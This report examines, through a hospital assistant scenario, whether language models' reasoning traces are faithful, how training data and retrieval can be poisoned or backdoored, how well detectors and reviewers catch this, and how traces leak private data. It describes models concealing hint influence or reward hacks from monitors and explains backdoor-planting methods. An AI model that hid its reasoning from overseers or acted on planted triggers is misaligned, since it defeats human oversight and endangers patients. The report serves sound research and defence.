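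These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. The judge behind the table decided whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. Young also tried a looser method that accepted any trace containing certain phrases and passed only the others to a panel of models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. So nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh under the stricter judge and first under the looser method. A supplier that advertises a single faithfulness score should therefore have to explain how the traces were judged.

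A doctor who sees only the finished letter has even less information. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words such as "professor", using 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. A word search is crude, because a trace can mention a professor to disagree, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The hospital would learn much more by showing doctors the trace, though the trace may contain private details that the letter leaves out.

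### Looking inside the model

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method most people learn, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had also traced which of the model's internal features contributed to the answer. Some of these features did calculate, but others worked like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". The model's explanation left out the lookup features.

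The model may have given this explanation without trying to hide anything. Its training data contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, so it was likely to write one, and ordinary training does not force that description to match the calculation.

Another example from the same research is more worrying for a hospital. The researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The trace looked like an ordinary derivation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. When they inspected the model, the researchers found that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find a value that would produce it. An assistant that did this with a referral letter would start from the letter's diagnosis and pick out the findings that fitted.

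Barez and colleagues give a general reason for such mismatches. A language model does many calculations at once and may reach the same answer by several routes. Its trace is a single sequence of text, so it can describe one route well and still omit others that influenced the answer.

Training can also teach a model to ignore its own written steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny models on arithmetic problems with one written step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps round at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) In some examples they replaced the 18 with a random number but left the final answer correct. When few steps were wrong, the models learned to calculate the answer from the written step. Above a certain error rate, they learned to calculate it directly from the question, and the written step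 no longer affected the answer. These models were far simpler than any medical assistant, but the hospital's notes could cause the same problem. If doctors recorded the right diagnoses with careless reasons, fine-tuning on their notes would reward a model for ignoring the reasons.

Inspecting a model's internal calculations would be the natural way to check for this, but the methods are still too limited. Tracing a calculation, as the researchers did for 36 + 59, takes a lot of work for each example, and Barez and colleagues say that the detailed methods don't scale to the most advanced models. An easier method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used probes to predict how a model would react to an error in its own trace, and the probes did much better than guessing the most common outcome.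 But pushing the internal numbers in the directions the probes had found changed the outcome in at most about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. The probes could therefore predict the model's reaction without having identified what caused it. For now, a hospital could perhaps use a probe to flag a possible problem, but not to explain how the model produced a particular letter.

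### Through the reasoning or around it

Hint experiments can only detect the causes that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general test. Call the prompt *P*, the trace *C* and the answer *A*. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the trace (*P* → *C* → *A*) or around it (*P* → *A*). In a faithful trace, what matters goes through. This gives three conditions:

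- The trace is sufficient if somebody who reads only the trace can tell what the answer will be. In symbols, H(*A* | *C*) is low, where H measures uncertainty.
- The trace is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already reveals about the answer. In symbols, I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, where I is the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the remaining uncertainty.
- The trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

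The quantities in the first two conditions are linked:

I(*P*; *A* | *C*) = H(*A* | *C*) − H(*A* | *P*, *C*).

Suppose a colleague reads only the assistant's trace and considers heart failure and pneumonia equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the patient's record then removes that uncertainty, 1 bit of information about the diagnosis came from the record without appearing in the trace.

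Jia and colleagues estimate these quantities in several ways, including blocking the direct route inside the model to see how far its answer shifts, and measuring whether the answer is more sensitive to small changes in the prompt or in the trace. They tested the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures, which don't use the judges' verdicts, also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One of the blocking measures ranked the models in the opposite order. A measure could easily rank two models correctly by chance, so the approach needs testing on many more.

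A discharge summary also shouldn't fully meet the completeness condition, because the assistant should copy doses straight from the record, and a trace containing everything relevant would have to repeat much of the patient's history. The test is better suited to a judgement, such as the diagnosis, than to the whole letter.

### Harder tasks depend more on the written steps

Jia and Mu tested necessity directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. A model that needs its written steps should carry on from the error and get the answer wrong. One that doesn't need them should still get it right, with or without pointing out the mistake. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google:

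| Task | Correct answers before the change | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers altered numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements in the school maths problems misled the model only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task misled it 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty evidently mattered much more than the kind of error.

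So at the hospital, a trace for an ordinary chest infection may have had little effect on the diagnosis, while a trace for unexplained weight loss is more likely to have shaped it. Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring traces, because they give no useful signal on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can step in. The second problem is less serious for a discharge letter, which can wait until a doctor has read it. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed errors less often, so the figures for Gemma may not apply to the hospital's model.

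In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using another method. They stopped a model at each step of its solution to a maths problem, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that share by clearly more than 10 percentage points. Solutions to the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, and solutions to easier problems had them less often. But in the small model they studied most closely, only about 2% of all steps were consequential.

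The other 98% of steps may still have been useful. If a model is certain to work out a sum, the step containing the sum doesn't change the odds, even though the solution needs it. The result shows that few steps settled a question that was still open.

The steps that influence a model's answer are hard to spot by reading. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second, which led it to find a wrong sign, raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than chance but fell far short of what was achievable. Doctors would have the same text to work from, though the experiment did not include them.

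Du and colleagues also asked a model for moral judgements about everyday disputes. 58% of its traces contained a consequential step when it had no hint about the answer, but only 15% did when it had one. The hint had usually determined the answer before the model began to write, and even the steps that mentioned the hint often had no effect.

### What an imperfect trace is still good for

Hint experiments may understate how accurately traces describe a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a paper by Zaman and Srivastava that warns of this. For example, a hint can determine the answer when a model is nearly undecided, and a trace that omits the hint may still describe the other considerations accurately. Hint experiments can also overstate a trace's accuracy, because a model that always mentions planted hints may leave out other influences that nobody tested.

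Traces that don't describe everything a model computed can also be useful for catching misbehaviour, as long as they often reveal it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that overseers could search traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expected this method to miss some cases and recommended using it alongside others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

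An admission in a trace is much stronger evidence than silence. If the assistant writes that it will follow the referral letter's diagnosis, the doctor knows what to check. Suppose instead that a colleague's mistaken opinion sways the assistant in 20% of the cases where one appears, and that the trace admits the influence 54% of the time, as with Young's professor hint. If the trace contains no admission, the chance that the opinion swayed the assistant falls only from 20% to about 10%.

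The doctor can also judge the trace as an argument, regardless of how the model produced it. She can check a claim that the X-ray shows fluid on the lungs, for example, by looking at the X-ray. Barez and colleagues grant that a textbook justification may help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model reached in some other way. But they worry that a fluent justification will make her trust the model too much and will hide its systematic errors. The trace is therefore most useful as a list of claims to check against the patient's record.

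Human experts also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, but Barez and colleagues argue for expecting more of models. They say that people can cross-examine human experts against documents and other evidence, and that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its written reasoning.

### Training can make traces better or worse

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write more revealing traces. A second model read each trace and predicted what the first would have answered if the prompt had been different, for instance without a hint such as a professor's opinion. The training rewarded traces that led to correct predictions. This raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by 35 points on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.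 For more general changes to the question, the gain was only 2 points.

The training aimed only to make the models disclose when they deferred to the professor, so it did not stop them from deferring. It also did not carry over to hints against an answer. This matters in medicine, where a note that sepsis is unlikely can be as influential as one that proposes a diagnosis. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before the training, but they improved more with it.

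Other methods leave the wording of the trace alone. Jia and colleagues weakened the direct route from prompt to answer while training small models. This made the models' shortcuts easier to see in their traces, and in some settings wrong hints misled the models less often. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's output. They tested the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it made the traces of all three easier to monitor.

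Rewarding a model for how its trace looks can lead it to disclose less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that put training pressure on the trace itself. The share of reward hacks the model failed to mention, meaning cases where it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant. A hospital that rewarded its assistant for tidy, reassuring traces could unintentionally teach it to leave out what a doctor most needs to see.

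### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A trace can't reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down, and newer models can do more of this unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason when they can't write out steps, and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training also reasoned better without a trace, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

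One of those design changes may already be in use. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before writing each token. The extra passes allow more reasoning between tokens. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI says in its system card, the published account of the model's testing, that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

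In Jia and Mu's experiment, how difficult a task was depended on the model, so a diagnosis that the hospital's current model can reach only by writing out its steps may be easy for its successor. The successor's diagnoses could be more accurate while its traces revealed less about how it reached them. The hospital would have to repeat its faithfulness tests whenever the supplier replaced the model, even if the new traces read just as well as the old ones.

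## How can a wrong or tampered output go unnoticed?

A language model drafting a medical letter states an invented allergy as confidently as a real one. Neither the model's parameters nor its written reasoning reliably shows where the allergy came from, so the doctor has to spot the error by reading the letter, and many errors cannot be detected that way.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

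Models learn whatever predicts the answer in their training data, including misleading cues. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells the best-known medical case, from the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another consisted of rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

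The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, and nobody could tell what other such patterns it had learned. An accuracy test would not have exposed the dangerous rule. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate.

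The hospital assistant could go wrong in the same way. If past letters from the cardiology ward nearly always listed a blood thinner, fine-tuning might teach the model to expect one, and this habit would raise its score on test letters from that ward. Records from another hospital are a better test, as are pairs of records that differ only in the suspected cue.

### Invented facts

Models also write things that appear nowhere in the record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from a language model's summaries of consultations. They found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

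A letter has many sentences, so its chance of containing an error is higher than the rate per sentence. If errors occurred independently, a 25-sentence letter would have a 31% chance of containing at least one invented statement and a 15% chance of containing a major one. Real errors probably cluster, and the rate depended on the instructions the model received, so the hospital would have to measure its own rate.

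A letter can contain such errors and still read well. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared summaries by doctors and by a language model for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated both sets about equal in overall quality, but found an average of 2.91 errors per summary in the model's and 1.82 in the doctors'.

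An invented fact can also be treated as evidence later. Once the letter is in the patient's record, the assistant will find the false allergy in an official document at the next admission. The error may even reach the model's parameters. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), assumes that organisations keep fine-tuning their models on data from daily operation. If a hospital did this with uncorrected letters, the assistant would be trained on its own mistakes.

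### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the deliberate version of this problem, someone puts corrupted material in the data a model learns from or retrieves. This may change the model's general behaviour, for example by making it recommend one drug too often. It may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A backdoored assistant might write accurate letters for most patients but leave out every allergy when a record contains a certain unusual phrase.

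A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns anything else. If the training data repeatedly pairs the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, linking the two lowers the loss. Training on text without the trigger doesn't push the model towards that behaviour, so it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its widely used R1 model. The text gave users a way to get past the model's safeguards. The researcher worked alone and needed no access to the company.

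In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

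Models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

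In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The hospital therefore can't count on a large collection of genuine notes to dilute a few planted ones. Outsiders could also introduce poisoned text if staff copy from referral letters into the notes.

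The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a medical assistant secretly change doses. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and any doctor would notice it. More complicated behaviour may require more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The leading commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

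### Poisoned medical knowledge

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers corrupted training data with AI-written medical misinformation, which is more plausible than gibberish. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the lead researchers work, the team added it to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. The attack needed no trigger, and corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to make harmful medical answers significantly more likely.

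Standard public benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned models, probably because an exam covering all of medicine has few questions on any one topic, so errors on that topic barely affect the score. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide the false articles in a web page's code, where visitors would not see them but software that gathers training data would still collect them.

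Two other studies also found that tampering can leave a model's test performance largely intact. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), which used real patient data, reports that poisoned fine-tuning did not markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks, although it noticeably shifted the models' weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes a method that uses no training data. Changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts while the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A supplier's good test results are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with its model.

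The *Nature Medicine* study got better results by checking outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models. The check also works on a rented model, because it needs only the output text. But it only catches claims that conflict with general medical knowledge. If both 5 and 50 milligrams are normal doses of a drug, the database cannot show which one a particular patient takes.

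### A sound model with poisoned sources

Many assistants look up reference documents before they write, so an attacker can corrupt those documents instead of the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts for each targeted question to a database of millions of documents, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The database's size offered little protection because the model reads only the few documents that the search ranks highest.

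Kiribuchi and colleagues group poisoned retrieval with prompt injection, but a poisoned document doesn't have to contain an instruction. It might give a maximum dose that is ten times too high. A filter for planted instructions would not catch this, and the model could even give a faithful account of its reasoning, because it did take the dose from the document.

Poisoned retrieval is easier to repair than a poisoned model. Once the hospital finds the false document, staff can delete it, and future letters will not draw on it. The hospital can also restrict the assistant to an approved set of references, record who changes them, and show the doctor the source passage next to each dose.

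### Why testing can miss a trigger

If a trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers. If the hospital tested the assistant on 10,000 records of 500 tokens each, the test would contain about 5 million three-token sequences. If the tokens were random, the chance that the test included the trigger would be about one in 200 million. Real records aren't random, but an attacker can choose a phrase that almost never occurs in them.

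Random testing is more likely to expose a backdoor if part of the trigger is enough to activate it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or garbled triggers often work, and that in some models a single token is enough. In the same random test, any given token would appear about 50 times. But attackers can reduce this weakness by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

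A hospital that rents a model can only send it text and read the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two methods of searching for backdoor triggers this way, using six backdoored models. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one model, neither method found a trigger. The first method produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and the second produced none in 1,200.

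### Backdoors that no practical test can find

More effort won't always reveal tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

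One method can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoor changes the model's answer only when small details of the input form a valid signature. A tester who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training, so a customer could not rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

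Another of their proofs covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers the procedure needs. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

Both results assume that the tester has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof for testers who can see the weights also applies only to two simple types of model, which are very different from today's language models. But for a customer who can only query the model, the theorem rules out any general test that would clear a dishonest supplier's classifier.

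Attackers who can only poison the training data are in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that a model learns from labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger. An attacker can plant such a backdoor only if training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then learn the same rule by rerunning the training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

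The defender needs examples of the trigger, which a hospital that suspects nothing will not have. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness in training. A dishonest supplier is therefore a greater threat to the hospital than an outsider who plants documents on the web.

### What detectors could find by 2026

Detection tools have improved, mostly for people who can inspect the weights. Microsoft's scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce some of this text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and output. Memorization threatens patients' privacy but helps the scanner, so a model trained to memorize less would presumably be harder to scan.

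According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when a trigger produces varied outputs, as it would with a backdoor that altered doses in otherwise normal letters.

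Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoor they had planted themselves. Their own method doesn't depend on it:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour.
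2. Give both models a larger and more varied set of prompts.
3. Inspect the prompts on which their internal calculations differ most.

The method was tested on a model with a backdoor that made it answer obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain Voldemort. On one measure, prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not set off the behaviour scored 3.7 above. The lower figure matters more in practice, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may have only similar prompts to work with. In the attack tested, an attacker who knew about the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

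Broader tests in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) were less encouraging. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Trying candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. Three automated searches that had to find the trigger without being given it never did, and instead found other phrases that got past the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to manipulate deserves suspicion.

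A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But suppressing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour. The hospital could use such features to spot letters it should hold back, but they would not always show how to repair the model. The researchers also knew the triggers, whereas the hospital would not.

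### Knowing where the data came from

Data provenance is the record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of each document, logging every change, and storing the data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. They also recommend signed hashes for the model itself. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so checking it would reveal a swapped model or an edit to 1.1% of the weights.

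But if the model was already poisoned when somebody signed the hash, the hash will still match. Similarly, provenance records can trace a note to a particular doctor but can't establish that the doctor was right. They are most useful after somebody finds a problem, when the hospital needs to know which other notes came from the same source.

Banerjee and Aarne explain why even excellent filtering before training may let through enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000. At the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiment, that is about 420 million tokens, or 0.0004% of a collection of 100 trillion. A stricter filter would also discard more good text.

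Some poisoned training data has no obvious signs for a filter to catch. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In other experiments, models acquired backdoors although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data and model auditing still seriously underdeveloped, and recommend combining several kinds of defence.

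The hospital can check its own notes more easily than a developer can check text from the web. It may have only tens of thousands of notes, each with a named author and date, and it can exclude text copied from outside letters. But it has to rely on the supplier's records for the public or commercial model it starts from.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

The doctor who signs the letter is the last check. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how well this check works by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

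For some cases, the clinicians also saw an AI prediction, either from a fairly accurate model or from one that relied on a misleading cue. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. With the biased models, the highlights often fell on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

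| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change in accuracy with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the accurate ones did good, and the explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. Most clinicians evidently followed the biased predictions without recognising what the highlights showed about them.

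Explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Neither experiment tested a modern language model, whose fluent written arguments may persuade people even more than highlighted images or phrases do.

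The hospital could measure how many errors its doctors catch by adding known errors to practice letters that it never sends. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, using planted bad samples. Suppose 15% of drafts contain a major invented fact, as in the earlier calculation, and doctors catch 80% of those drafts. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would still send out about 550 seriously wrong letters a year, each with a doctor's signature.

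## Does making the reasoning visible expose the data?

A doctor can check the assistant's letter more easily with its reasoning trace, but the trace may contain information that the letter rightly leaves out. For example, the nurse remarked that a patient is thinking of leaving her husband, who has the same family doctor. The assistant might write in its trace that the letter should not mention her plan because her husband could learn of it through the practice. The trace would then hold another copy of her secret, along with the name of the person who must not learn it.

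### How often traces contain private data

In *Leaky Thoughts* (June 2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues measured how often this happens. They invented 20 people and gave each 26 personal details, such as an age, an address and health conditions. A model received one person's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one of the details. They instructed the model to write placeholders instead of the real details in its trace.

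The eight reasoning models tested included at least one real detail in 19% to 78% of their traces, and six of them did so in about half. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. The 19% and 78% rates came from two versions of the same model, s1 and s1.1, so a hospital can't assume that an update will behave like the version it tested.

The researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. The share of answers that did not reveal private details rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces that used such details also rose, by about 12 points.

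*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) tested what happens when a user asks for somebody else's data. Each model's instructions contained three invented records, one of them the user's own, and a rule against sharing anything from the other two. The 630 requests covered six languages and five settings, including a hospital's patient portal. A record counted as leaked if the reply contained an identifying detail other than the name, such as a birth date or a diagnosis.

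The table covers only replies in which the model finished reasoning within the length limit. In the last column, the rule also prohibited repeating personal data in the reasoning.

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Leak only in the trace, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 17% |
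| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

If only the answers were tested, Olmo 3.1 32B Think would rate as highly as the two Gemma models, although it wrote out a protected record in its reasoning in half of its replies.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in its answers but increased leaks overall. The share of answers that leaked a record fell from 55% to 42%. With reasoning on, however, 65% of replies leaked a record in the answer, the reasoning trace or both, so about 23% leaked one only in the trace.

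Switching reasoning on could lower or raise the hospital's total leakage, depending on who can read the traces. If a share *q* of them reaches somebody unauthorised, the total is 42% + 23% × *q*, which is below the original 55% when *q* is less than about 0.57. With this model, a hospital would leak less than before if it kept nearly all traces private, but more if it showed them to every user.

Reasoning does not always reduce leaks in a model's answers. In Apertus 8B, it raised the answer leak rate from 69% to 79%, consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found in conversations between agents.

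Most of Otroshi Shahreza's requests were attempts to get protected data, and nothing outside the model controlled access to it. A well-built patient portal would never load another patient's record, so these rates don't predict how often real portals leak. But even when the user only asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated other people's data in 32% of its replies, nearly always in the reasoning trace, which a user would see only if it was visible or stored.

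### Conclusions that appear only in the trace

A trace can also contain a secret that is in no single record. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining several sources, as in MemJoin. In their opening example, an assistant preparing an expense report infers from four harmless records that the employee is probably looking for another job.

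Turning on reasoning cut the average share of answers that revealed the conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4% across four models. But in 11.0% of the 4,000 outputs, the conclusion appeared only in the trace. Counting both the answer and the trace, the models revealed it in 92.4% of outputs. This was again more than without reasoning, though the increase was much smaller than for Qwen3 8B.

In another 10% of outputs, the conclusion appeared in the answer but not in the trace. A privacy reviewer who read only the traces would miss these cases, so the hospital would need to check the letters as well.

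### Why instructions to keep data out help so little

In Otroshi Shahreza's study, the rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning did not significantly reduce leakage there for any model. The only significant change was an increase for Olmo 3 7B Think.

One reason is that models do much of their reasoning in writing. Green and colleagues examined 100 reasoning traces that contained private data and found that in about three-quarters of the leaks, the model simply recalled a single detail. Asked whether to share the user's age, a model would begin by writing the age, which the researchers compare to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to.

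Another reason is that developers mostly train models to follow instructions in their answers, not in their traces. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, tested whether training could fix this. They trained six small models on worked maths problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write it as bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples mentioned privacy. The software then used one small set of extra parameters while the model wrote its trace and another while it wrote its answer.

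The training carried over to privacy. On a test in which models had to keep passwords and confidential information out of their traces, Qwen3 14B's overall privacy score rose from 41% to 93%, and it got better at giving the information to users who had the right password. But its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 45% to 28%, and all the other models got worse at maths too. The smallest model also leaked more passwords after the training. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set caused part of the damage, so a developer with more data might do better.

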